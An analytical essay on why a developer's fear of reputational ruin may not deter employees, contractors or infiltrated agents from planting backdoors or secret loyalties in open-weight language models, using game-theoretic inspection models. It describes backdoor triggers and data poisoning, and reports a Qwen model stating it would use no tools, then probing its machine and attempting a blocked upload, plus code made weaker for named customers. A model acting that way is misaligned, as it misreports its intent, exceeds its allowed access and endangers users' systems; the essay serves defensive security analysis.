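# Insiders and infiltrated agents as a gap in commercial deterrence of AI model backdoors

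## What commercial deterrence claims about model backdoors

Commercial deterrence occurs when the prospect of losing customers, revenue and reputation restrains a company. In the debate over AI models that anyone can download, people cite it as a reason for trust. They argue that a developer that hid harmful behaviour in its own model would be ruined once somebody found it, so no sensible developer will try. Most of the debate concerns Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose models many Western products now use, but the argument would apply equally to Meta in the United States or Mistral in France.

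### Weights, training and hidden behaviour

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the weights by training. In the long first stage, pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Post-training then uses smaller and mostly private data to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, how it writes code and how it operates other software. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions at any stage. A reviewer therefore can't look through the weights for the line that causes unwanted behaviour, as a patient reviewer can with the source code of an ordinary program.

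An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, usually without its training data. A fully open-source model also comes with the data and the training code. According to KrASIA's August 2026 article *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, none of the Chinese models at the centre of the debate is fully open-source, because their developers all withhold the data.

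A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only under conditions they chose. The trigger is the word, date or context that activates it. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person, company or state, with or without a trigger. One way to produce either is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

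A bank's programmers might ask a model to write code for a customer website. The model's code is nearly always ordinary, but when the request includes the bank's name, which is the backdoor's trigger, the model leaves out the check that stops one customer from opening another customer's account. The backdoor's author doesn't need inside access to the bank's computers, because anyone who knows about the missing check can exploit it through the public website. If the same model had a secret loyalty to a cloud company, it might steer every design towards that company's services without needing a trigger.

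The example also shows how the deterrence argument differs from another common reassurance. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, from the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a belief that has guided adoption for nearly two years, that a firm's data cannot leave the building if the firm runs the weights on its own servers. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University told KrASIA much the same. This is right for the weights alone, which are just a file of numbers. It is a less safe assumption when the model can run commands on a machine with network access, and running the weights locally does not protect against flawed code, which the customer installs on its own systems. A user has to rely on testing or on the developer's motives to guard against that sort of backdoor.

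### The argument, step by step

The deterrence argument is in general circulation and belongs to no particular author. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The developer depends on adoption. It needs people to download the model, build on it and eventually pay for something.
2. Nobody can recall published weights. Anyone may examine them for as long as they like, including with methods that do not exist yet.
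3. The discovery of a backdoor would end adoption, probably for all of the developer's models.
4. A developer that cares about its future will therefore not plant one.

*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a 2024 post on an Open Source Initiative forum, contains two parts of the deterrence argument. It says businesses can deploy large models from Meta and Mistral because of the creator's reputation and regulation, and because wide use would expose certain vulnerabilities. The post argues that neither reason applies to small developers with few users, and that there is no way to trust their models without inspecting the training data.

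The claim that Chinese AI companies depend on adoption is well supported. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that Chinese companies release weights partly to contribute to research and partly to build acceptance overseas. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds investment, talent and a possible path to revenue as reasons, and notes that Chinese firms short of chips find it hard to serve users themselves while also training the next model. These companies now have a good deal of adoption to lose. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year before March 2026, according to Cohere, which cites the site's own report. Alibaba says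 its models have been downloaded more than three billion times.

State support weakens this first step somewhat. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A firm partly funded by the state has less to fear from losing customers. The report also describes new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. These licences support the first step, because a developer that has begun to charge has revenue to protect.

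The other weakness is that developers suffer part of the penalty even if they have done nothing wrong. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) highlights a 2025 passage by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen (Alibaba's model family) or DeepSeek simply because the models are Chinese. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The penalty deters only to the extent that a guilty developer loses more business than an innocent one, and with these customers the difference is already small.

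A case involving an American company shows that customers do punish suspicion. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10 July 2026, after security researchers alleged that it contained hidden code for detecting users in China or with ties to Chinese AI laboratories, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*. China issued an official warning the same week, according to CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The case is imperfect evidence because the two firms were already at odds and Alibaba told its staff to switch to Qoder, its own competing product. The disputed code was also in the application, where researchers can read it, rather than in a model's weights.

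This difference matters for the second step, which is the soft spot of the argument. "Anyone can examine the weights" is true, but it does not follow that anyone would find the backdoor. Willison put the difficulty down to the missing training data: without it, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it generates. How well current tests do is a separate subject, but the argument needs more from them than is usually admitted. Write *G* for what the developer would gain from a backdoor, *L* for the extra loss if it came out, and *d* for the chance that somebody finds it and persuades customers that it was deliberate. The developer refrains when

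*d* × *L* > *G*.

The chance *d* need not be high for deterrence to work. A company worth 20 billion dollars that faces a one-in-ten chance of complete ruin has an expected loss of 2 billion dollars, and few backdoors could be worth that much to a business. The argument therefore holds even when detection is fairly weak, as long as the company itself is making the decision.

### The public record up to late 2026

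As of summer 2026, nobody had publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Albergotti (2026) wrote on 29 July, in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of such backdoors. Viola Zhou reported the same for the news site Rest of World a few days later, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told KrASIA that planting a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented instance. He also doubted that one would work in practice, because current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably.

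Two episodes in October 2026 tested that record. In the more dramatic one, Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule to catch malware downloads, a routine exercise from a Microsoft benchmark. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short placeholder string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, blocked the request. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

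The attempt by Alibaba's Qwen model to send a file to Beijing looked like a backdoor but probably was not one. Cohere put the rate of the behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule. To study the behaviour, Cohere supplied the start of a network command and let the model complete it. At one such step, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour under study, although the original attempt had no such help. Ordinary training could also explain the behaviour. Developers train models to act on their own in thousands of simulated work environments and reward finished tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same, as Сизов (2026) explained in *ШІ модель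 Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*.

The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the upload destination varied between replays. This is evidence against a planted backdoor, since a spy would want the data to reach a particular place. An early sceptic reviewed the logs published by Cohere, which sells competing models to governments, and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but none that Alibaba had planted anything.

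The other episode is closer to the bank example. Hirundo, a company that sells modifications to AI models, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write applications for different named customers. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reported that an application was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the request named a US defence contractor than when it named a Chinese one. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gave the shares of hackable applications as 70 and 59 percent and reported that researchers disagree about the cause. Hirundo traced the gap to the weights and closed it by removing what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

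A word in the request changes the security of the code, so the pattern looks like a backdoor trigger. But a backdoor requires intent, and there is no evidence that anyone intended this. Political training could plausibly have affected the model's coding without anyone planning it. The 59 percent figure may be more worrying. When well over half of a model's applications are vulnerable even for the favoured customer, a planted flaw is easier to miss among the ordinary ones.

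Neither episode changes the position of last summer. One of the five findings in the joint House report of 20 November 2026 is that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This finding is a warning about the tests, not a report that anyone has found a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so governments may know more than is public.

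A clean record should reassure users more the likelier it is that someone would have found a backdoor if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that a user initially puts the chance that a model contains a backdoor at 5 percent. If public scrutiny would by now have caught it nine times out of ten, a clean record lowers that estimate to about 0.5 percent. If scrutiny would have caught it only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to about 4.5 percent. For a rare trigger known only to its author, the second assumption seems much closer to the truth.

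At that level of detection, the clean record is nearly worthless as evidence, but the deterrent may still hold because the loss *L* is so large. It can hold only if that loss falls on whoever decides whether to insert a backdoor.

### The company as one person

In this argument, the company is a single person who would gain from the backdoor, decides whether to plant it, and suffers the consequences if it is discovered. How accurate this is depends on who plants the backdoor.

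If management plants the backdoor for its own purposes, the picture is accurate enough, and commercial deterrence applies in full.

A state may instead force management to plant a backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee allege that developers of the AI in American businesses increasingly "answer to Beijing", and Webster is certain that the Chinese government could stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. A government with that much power over a company could presumably also demand a backdoor. It would weigh the company's loss alongside the damage to China's reputation and to a policy of open release that Xi Jinping endorsed in July 2026.

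In the third case, which the following discussion concerns, someone plants a backdoor without management's knowledge. The culprit could be an employee with private motives, a contractor, or an infiltrated agent, meaning an insider whom an outside body such as an intelligence service placed or recruited. This can happen to a developer in any country, whether or not it publishes its weights. Cohere observed of the Qwen upload that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell an accident of training from a deliberate design. With a backdoor of this kind, the laboratory's own management could not tell either. The company would bear the whole loss, while the person responsible might bear very little. The company's fear of ruin can therefore restrain the culprit only through whatever checks the company runs on its own people.

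## Whether a penalty on the company deters a person inside it

A company's loss can directly hurt someone who works there, through shares or a lost job. It can also deter that person indirectly, because a company that fears the loss may police its staff. Economists have studied both effects since the 1960s, mostly for fraud, pollution and price-fixing, and much of their reasoning also applies to a planted backdoor.

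### What each person stands to lose

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. Write *Y* for what the offence brings in, *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment expressed in money, and *U* for the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. The expected satisfaction from the offence is then

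*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. Becker counted both money and "psychic" income in *Y*, so the formula covers an employee who acts out of conviction or a grudge as well as one who takes a bribe.

This formula does not include the company's loss. If a backdoor costs the developer a billion dollars, the employee who planted it does not face a higher chance of prison or a longer sentence, unless the company reacts in some way. Owning shares gives the employee a little more to lose. An engineer who owns 0.01 percent of the earlier 20-billion-dollar company, with its one-in-ten chance of ruin, has 2 million dollars at stake and an expected loss of 200,000 dollars. That might be enough to make the engineer refuse a small bribe, but an intelligence service could pay far more, and the engineer may be able to sell the shares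 before the backdoor becomes public.

The intelligence officer who recruits the engineer has no shares or job at the company. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, lists diplomatic damage and possible sanctions as the consequences for a state that gets caught. These fall on the state, and the officer may hardly notice them. The state might also care a good deal about its AI companies' foreign sales, while the officer's superiors care mainly about gathering intelligence. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a founding paper on conflicts of interest inside organisations, notes that it is as difficult to get one person to act in another's interest in government bureaus as in companies.

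If the officer works for a rival state, that state may welcome the company's ruin. An intelligence service that wants a foreign developer to fail benefits from the backdoor while it stays hidden, and from the damage to the company if it is discovered. The commercial penalty then adds to the incentive to plant a backdoor.

| Who decides | Gain while the backdoor stays hidden | Loss if it comes out | Weight given to the company's ruin |
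|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | Whatever the backdoor is worth to the business | Customers, revenue and reputation | Full |
| An employee acting alone | Money, revenge or service to a cause | Job and shares, possibly prison | Very small |
| An officer of the developer's own state | Intelligence and promotion | A failed operation, with diplomatic costs to the state | Some, through harm to a national industry |
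| An officer of a rival state | Intelligence and promotion | A failed operation, with diplomatic costs to the state | None, or it counts as a gain |

### How the company's loss reaches its staff

Jensen and Meckling called the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can post a bond that is forfeited for misbehaviour. Neither works perfectly, and Jensen and Meckling called the remaining harm the residual loss. They studied top managers who run a company less profitably than its owners would like, where the residual loss is a somewhat lower company value. At an AI developer, the residual loss could include the harm from a planted backdoor, which might wipe out the company's value entirely.

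They also warned against thinking of a company as a person with intentions. They remarked that people seldom make this mistake about the wheat market but often make it about organisations. People who rely on the deterrence argument make the same mistake about AI developers.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, gave the standard argument for punishing a company for what an employee did. Employees usually can't pay for the harm they cause, and the state finds it expensive to catch and punish them. The company can often do this more cheaply, and its own liability gives it a reason to. It can punish wrongdoers itself. It can also make wrongdoing harder through what Arlen and Kraakman call preventive measures, such as screening new staff or requiring several people to approve a decision, and make wrongdoers more likely to be caught through policing measures, such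 as monitoring and investigation. Liability also makes the company's threats to punish believable, because staff can see that it has a reason to carry them out.

Arlen and Kraakman wrote about legal penalties but noted that a damaged reputation can have similar effects. With a backdoor, deterrence may have to come mostly from reputation. Under US law as they described it, a company is generally liable for an employee's crime only if the employee meant to benefit the company. Courts apply this test loosely, but someone who plants a backdoor for a foreign service is hardly trying to help the employer. The law elsewhere may be narrower still. According to ProMarket's introduction to later work by Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, many states limit liability to the board or senior management, which can shield the company from sanctions for what its ordinary employees do.

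Customers who abandon a developer after a scandal are unlikely to ask how carefully it watched its staff. Their reaction therefore resembles strict liability, under which a company pays for a wrong however careful it was. Arlen and Kraakman found that strict liability encourages prevention but can discourage policing. In their example, without monitoring, five employees break the rules and each has a one-in-five chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the rules, but the authorities learn of half the cases, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of the monitoring. The company therefore saves money by not monitoring, and a larger fine increases the saving.

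This applies only in part to a backdoor. A check before release lets the developer remove the backdoor before any customer runs the model, so it has less to fear from finding one. But the developer can't recall the weights of a model it has already published. If it re-examines last year's model and finds a backdoor, it will have to tell its customers or hope that no employee does. Although a warning would help those customers, a developer that depends on its reputation has a fairly strong motive not to re-examine old releases.

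Pay is a weaker deterrent here than in ordinary corporate crime. Arlen and Kraakman observed that tying pay to long-run profits removes the temptation for an employee whose only motive is to earn more by raising those profits. Companies can also pay above the market rate, so that employees lose more if they are dismissed. Neither measure does much to deter an infiltrated agent, who uses the job as cover while working for someone else.

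Staff also have to believe that the company is watching. Arlen and Kraakman gave the example of a brokerage firm that says it tapes its brokers' telephone calls. A broker often can't tell whether the firm is recording or whether anyone will listen. An engineer who adds examples to a post-training dataset is in much the same position. If nobody has ever asked about an odd batch of data, the engineer will probably conclude that nobody reads the data, regardless of the security policy.

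The managers who decide how much to inspect are also agents of the shareholders, with interests of their own. They have to deal with the delayed releases and annoyed researchers that checks cause, while the shareholders bear most of the loss from a backdoor. That loss may also come years later, when those managers work somewhere else. In practice, the company therefore probably has less incentive to police its staff than its total loss would suggest.

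### The individual's legal exposure

Few employees could pay for the damage a backdoor might do, so the personal deterrent has to come mostly from the threat of prison. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider who gets caught to face prosecution under espionage laws and possibly a civil suit. They think this deters some people but still rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt such an attack.

The law on insiders who subvert a model is not fully settled. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer crime, but its application to authorised employees who subvert a model through legitimate access is, to their knowledge, "legally untested". Computer-crime law is largely about people who enter systems without permission,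 and an engineer whose job is to change training data has permission to change it. The Economic Espionage Act may also be less straightforward to apply, since it is a law about trade secrets and its drafters mainly had theft in mind.

None of this makes planting a backdoor lawful, and prosecutors often have other charges available. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The charge is an allegation, and it concerns eavesdropping rather than tampering with a model. The employee, an engineer, had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026). Whatever the reason for that ticket,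 an insider who plans to be abroad before anyone finds the backdoor has much less to fear from a long sentence, and a backdoor that lies dormant for two years gives them plenty of time to leave.

Outside the United States, an employee's legal exposure depends on local law and on who wanted the backdoor. If he acted for the government of the country where he lives, that government will probably protect him.

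A prosecutor would also have to identify the culprit and prove intent. Intent can be hard to prove, as the dispute over Qwen's attempted upload showed. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, though he said none of the prominent theories explained why. If that belief is right, a severe sentence that almost nobody receives is a poor deterrent.

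### A small inspection game

Becker's formula takes the probability of conviction as given. In a company, that probability depends on how often managers check for wrongdoing, which depends on how likely they think they are to find any. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that ignoring this kind of dependence leads to wrong conclusions. The chance of rain stays the same whether or not people carry umbrellas, but police adjust their patrols to how much drivers speed. If a higher fine reduces speeding, police patrol less, and speeding becomes attractive again. Tsebelis concluded that, in equilibrium, a larger penalty changes how often police enforce the law but not the amount of crime.

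The same reasoning gives a rough measure of indirect deterrence. The following game is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. An insider decides whether to plant a backdoor in a model due for release. Managers decide whether to inspect the model without knowing what the insider has done.

- Inspection costs the company *c* and catches a backdoor with probability *d*.
- An uncaught backdoor surfaces later with probability *s*, and then costs the company *L*.
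- The insider gains *B* if nobody catches the backdoor before release, and loses *F* if the inspection catches it.

The letter *d* here refers only to the company's own inspection. Public discovery, which *d* stood for in the earlier inequality, is now *s*.

If managers always inspect and *F* is large enough, the insider doesn't plant a backdoor, and the inspections waste money. If managers then stop inspecting, the insider plants one every time, and inspection becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which managers inspect and the insider plants backdoors unpredictably, and neither can do better by changing how often they do so.

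For managers to be indifferent, an inspection must save exactly what it costs. A backdoor that is certainly there would cost the company *s* × *L* on average, and an inspection prevents a share *d* of this. The expected saving is therefore the planting rate times *d* × *s* × *L*. Setting it equal to *c* gives

planting rate = *c* / (*d* × *s* × *L*).

The insider must be indifferent too. Planting brings in *B*, except that an inspection which succeeds turns this gain into a loss of *F*, a swing of *B* + *F*. The expected value of planting is zero when

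inspection rate = *B* / (*d* × (*B* + *F*)).

Let an inspection cost 5 million dollars and a public scandal 1 billion. The planting rate then depends on how good the inspection is and how likely an uncaught backdoor is to surface:

| Chance that inspection catches it (*d*) | Chance that it surfaces later (*s*) | Planting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 percent |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 percent |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 percent |

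In this game, the company's potential loss helps deter the insider. Raising the cost of the scandal from 1 billion dollars to 10 billion cuts the planting rate in the middle row from 20 percent to 2 percent, because managers have ten times as much reason to look. The strength of the deterrent depends on the product of *d*, *s* and *L*, so it is weaker when a backdoor is hard to find, and weaker still if the backdoor is also unlikely to surface.

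In the last row, a one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar scandal would make the company refuse any backdoor worth less than 100 million dollars to it, but the insider still plants one every time. An inspection costs 5 million dollars. If it catches only one backdoor in twenty, it saves the company exactly that much on average, even when a backdoor is certainly there.

Arlen and Kraakman's point about the cost of detection also applies here. Suppose catching a backdoor costs the company 250 million dollars, because the release is delayed and the news gets out anyway. In the top row, this halves what an inspection saves, and the planting rate doubles to 4 percent.

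The planting rate does not depend on the insider's own punishment, *F*. If the insider in the top row gains 1 million dollars from success and loses 4 million if caught, managers inspect 40 percent of releases. If a harsher law raises that loss to 9 million, they inspect 20 percent and the planting rate stays at 2 percent, so the law saves the company money on inspections but does not make its models safer.

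Inspection also deters nobody if the punishment is too small. The inspection rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a mixed equilibrium requires *F* to be at least *B* × (1 − *d*) / *d*. If inspection catches half of all backdoors, the insider's loss if caught must at least equal the gain, and if it catches one in twenty, the loss must be at least 19 times the gain. At that lower detection rate, an insider who stands to gain 1 million dollars will plant a backdoor even if inspection is certain, unless they expect to lose at least 19 million if caught. The 20 percent in the middle row assumes a punishment at least that large and rises to 100 percent with a smaller one.

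### When a company has no reason to look

The analysis so far assumes that managers know someone on the staff would plant a backdoor if it paid. Real managers don't know this, and most of them probably employ no such person. Suppose that 1 percent of developers have such an insider and that no developer can tell whether it is one of them. With the favourable figures in the top row, an inspection saves 250 million dollars if there is a backdoor. Averaged over all developers, the saving is at most 2.5 million dollars, which is less than the 5 million an inspection costs. A developer that follows its commercial interest will therefore not inspect, and inspections will not stop the insiders at the 1 percent from planting backdoors.

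Inspection would begin to be worth its cost if 2 percent of developers had such an insider, or 20 percent if it caught only one backdoor in twenty. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002), an analysis of the debate that Tsebelis started, finds more generally that when an inspection costs more than the inspector can gain from it, nobody inspects and nobody complies, however large the punishment.

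This seems to be the most serious weakness in the idea that a developer's fear of ruin protects its users from its staff. The fear leads to checks only if managers think that infiltration is fairly likely or that the checks would work fairly well. An honest developer with a great deal to lose can still reasonably decide not to check. Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar view without using a game-theoretic model. They accept that companies have reputational reasons to keep their models free of tampering, but doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary research and engineering funded.

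The calculation counts only the company's own loss. If a planted flaw let criminals into thousands of customers' systems, the total damage could far exceed the developer's lost sales. An inspection may therefore be well worth its cost for users even when it isn't for the developer.

### Where the game is too simple

Tsebelis (1990) maintained that his result holds under a wide variety of conditions, while Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that it holds in some games and fails in others. The objection that matters most for AI developers is in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992). They showed that penalties do affect behaviour if the policy-maker moves first, by announcing a policy and keeping to it.

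A developer can commit to an inspection rate by running controls on every release, or on a fixed share of releases chosen at random. In the top row, where the insider stands to gain 1 million dollars or lose 4 million, the mixed equilibrium costs the company an average of 10 million dollars per release. If the company could commit to inspecting slightly more than 40 percent of releases, and its staff believed it would, the insider would stop planting backdoors and the cost would fall to about 2 million dollars per release. A harsher punishment would then also help, because the company could deter the insider with fewer inspections.

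A fixed inspection rule is also worthwhile when insiders are rare. If 1 percent of developers have an insider and nobody inspects, the average developer expects to lose 5 million dollars per release. The rule costs 2 million dollars and prevents that loss, even though each inspection looks like a bad investment on its own, because a rule that staff know about prevents backdoors as well as catching them. The rule is hard to keep to because, when it works, inspections find nothing year after year, and somebody will eventually propose cutting them to save money. No such rule helps if inspection catches only one backdoor in twenty and an insider who is caught still loses only four times what the backdoor would have gained them.

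The game also gives both sides an all-or-nothing choice, although a backdoor can be more or less ambitious and an inspection more or less thorough. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that Tsebelis's result requires such all-or-nothing choices and fairly small changes in the penalty. Franckx likewise found that small changes in fines leave the offender's behaviour unchanged, whereas large ones can alter it. A much harsher sentence might therefore deter some insiders after all, or at least make them more cautious. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a published exchange, William Bianco objected that the model should be a repeated game rather than a single encounter. A repeated game suits a developer with several releases a year, whose staff have time to learn how often it actually inspects.

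Laboratory results are mixed. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction experimentally and found that harsher punishment did lead to less inspection. But Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, found that it also deterred offenders, which they attributed to people's limited strategic thinking. Participants in such experiments play for small sums. An intelligence service planning an operation has more time to think and may behave more like the calculating player in the theory, so the deterrent effect found in the laboratory offers little reassurance.

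The game also simplifies in the insider's favour by assuming that nobody pursues them after the model is released. Suppose instead that the company can trace a backdoor to the person responsible in some fraction *a* of the cases that surface, and that the insider then suffers the full loss *F* but keeps the gain *B*. Even without any inspection, the insider refrains if *s* × *a* × *F* is greater than *B*. With *s* at 0.5, the loss must be more than 20 times the gain if the chance of tracing the insider is one in ten, but only more than 2.5 times if it is eight in ten. A provenance record, which shows where data or weights came from and who changed them, could therefore deter insiders even if nobody inspects the model before release. It is less likely to deter someone who has already left the country or who worked through a colleague's account.

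Insiders also misjudge their chances of being caught. An insider who overestimates the company's vigilance may give up an attempt that would have succeeded, so some companies no doubt benefit from looking stricter than they are. A confident insider may instead underestimate that vigilance. Users can't rely on insiders making either mistake.

The game also leaves out conscience and loyalty, which probably restrain far more people than any calculation does. Most engineers would not sabotage their own work even if they were certain to get away with it, which is the reason for assuming that 1 percent of developers or fewer employ a willing insider. But an intelligence service looks for the exceptions or sends its own agent, and it will try hardest at the developers whose models are used by the customers that interest it most. Among those developers, the true share with a willing insider could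 be well above the average.

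## Who could act without management's knowledge

Some people who could plant a backdoor without management's knowledge want money or revenge, some serve a government, and some wouldn't know they were taking part. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely to try. States have strategic reasons to tamper with an adversary's AI and plenty of money to do it, and they have already attacked nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to try despite the legal risk, since insiders already have access and know where the monitoring has gaps. Terrorist groups get the same rating but have less chance of success than states. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals seeking money because they think tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware or theft.

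This ranking is a judgement based on motive, means and past behaviour, without probabilities. The categories overlap, since an intelligence service may work through an employee. Banerjee and Aarne wrote about threats to American AI, so the states they consider are foreign. A German bank that runs a Chinese or American model also has to consider the developer's own government. Leaving out criminals seems questionable for models that write code, because an extortion gang could afford a large bribe if a model put the same flaw into thousands of websites.

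### Employees acting for themselves

An employee may act out of a grievance or for a political cause. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists both motives alongside espionage and sabotage for a foreign adversary. The employee need not be senior. Banerjee and Aarne point to junior researchers and engineers who work directly on training, because they handle data and weights as part of their job and attract less attention than an executive.

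An insider acting without a state's backing has no agency to pay for a lawyer or arrange a new life abroad. Prison and the end of a career in AI are therefore real deterrents, provided the company could trace the backdoor to that person.

A grievance is also an odd reason to plant a backdoor, which may do nothing for years and which its author can't boast about. An angry engineer has quicker ways to hurt an employer, such as deleting files or leaking the weights. Ideology is a more plausible motive. Someone who believes a model should favour a particular country or cause may be content for it to do so quietly, and may accept the risk of prison. A secret loyalty would probably suit this person better than a backdoor with a trigger.

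### Recruited and placed employees

An intelligence service can recruit a developer's employee through money, shared beliefs or threats, or it can have its own agent apply for a job there. Recruitment is usually quicker and provides someone colleagues already trust. A placed agent is loyal to the service from the start but may wait years for a useful position. In both cases the service can supply the expertise, so the insider needs access more than skill.

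The service can also reduce the insider's fear of punishment by promising a way out of the country. If it can reach the insider's relatives, the insider may fear refusing more than getting caught.

According to Delaney and colleagues, even leading developers acknowledge that their current security can't reliably stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a national intelligence service. They cite Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards, and wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is one company's admission, but a developer that has published nothing on the subject doesn't deserve more trust for that. Delaney and colleagues add that even world-class vetting of staff can't remove the risk, because foreign agents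 are so hard to catch.

Some companies are now looking for outside expertise. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Such recruits know how intelligence services operate, but customers outside the United States may find them less reassuring because they also have former colleagues in a US intelligence service.

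People outside the company may never learn whether an insider acted alone or for a foreign state. After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device, the US government did not say which was the case, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

### Contractors and data suppliers

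Developers buy some of their post-training data from other firms, which may in turn pay freelancers to write or grade examples. A contractor can have any of an employee's motives but has weaker ties to the developer. Contractors usually own no shares in it, and many expect to leave within months. A supplier that loses one customer still has others. A freelancer who works under a username from another country may have no realistic chance of being prosecuted, and several layers of subcontracting can hide who wrote a given example. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than pre-training data, because developers expect attacks through the public internet and may underestimate insiders.

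The contractor may also be innocent. If an intruder steals a supplier's password, the developer sees a trusted partner delivering data as usual. Employees' accounts are vulnerable in the same way. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US government definition of insider risk that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Punishing the owner of a stolen account at best makes other owners more careful. It does not deter the thief, who may be an intelligence officer safe in their own country.

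### A senior executive acting alone

Banerjee and Aarne give executives particular attention. A chief executive or chief technology officer can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sudden jump in AI capability, when an executive might be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty and use it to shape public policy or serve private interests. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for concentrated power without accountability.

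Those precedents are not very close, because they mainly involve companies deceiving outsiders with the knowledge of several people inside the company. An executive who wants to hide a backdoor from the rest of management will usually need an engineer to put it in, and that engineer becomes a witness. The executive's rank offers some protection, because staff hesitate to question instructions from the top, but it also draws attention.

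Executives tend to own far more of the company than their staff do, so they would lose more than an engineer or contractor if it collapsed. Commercial deterrence is therefore strongest for executives, whom internal controls restrain least. It could still fail if an executive values political influence above money, or if a government has leverage over them.

### AI agents as insiders

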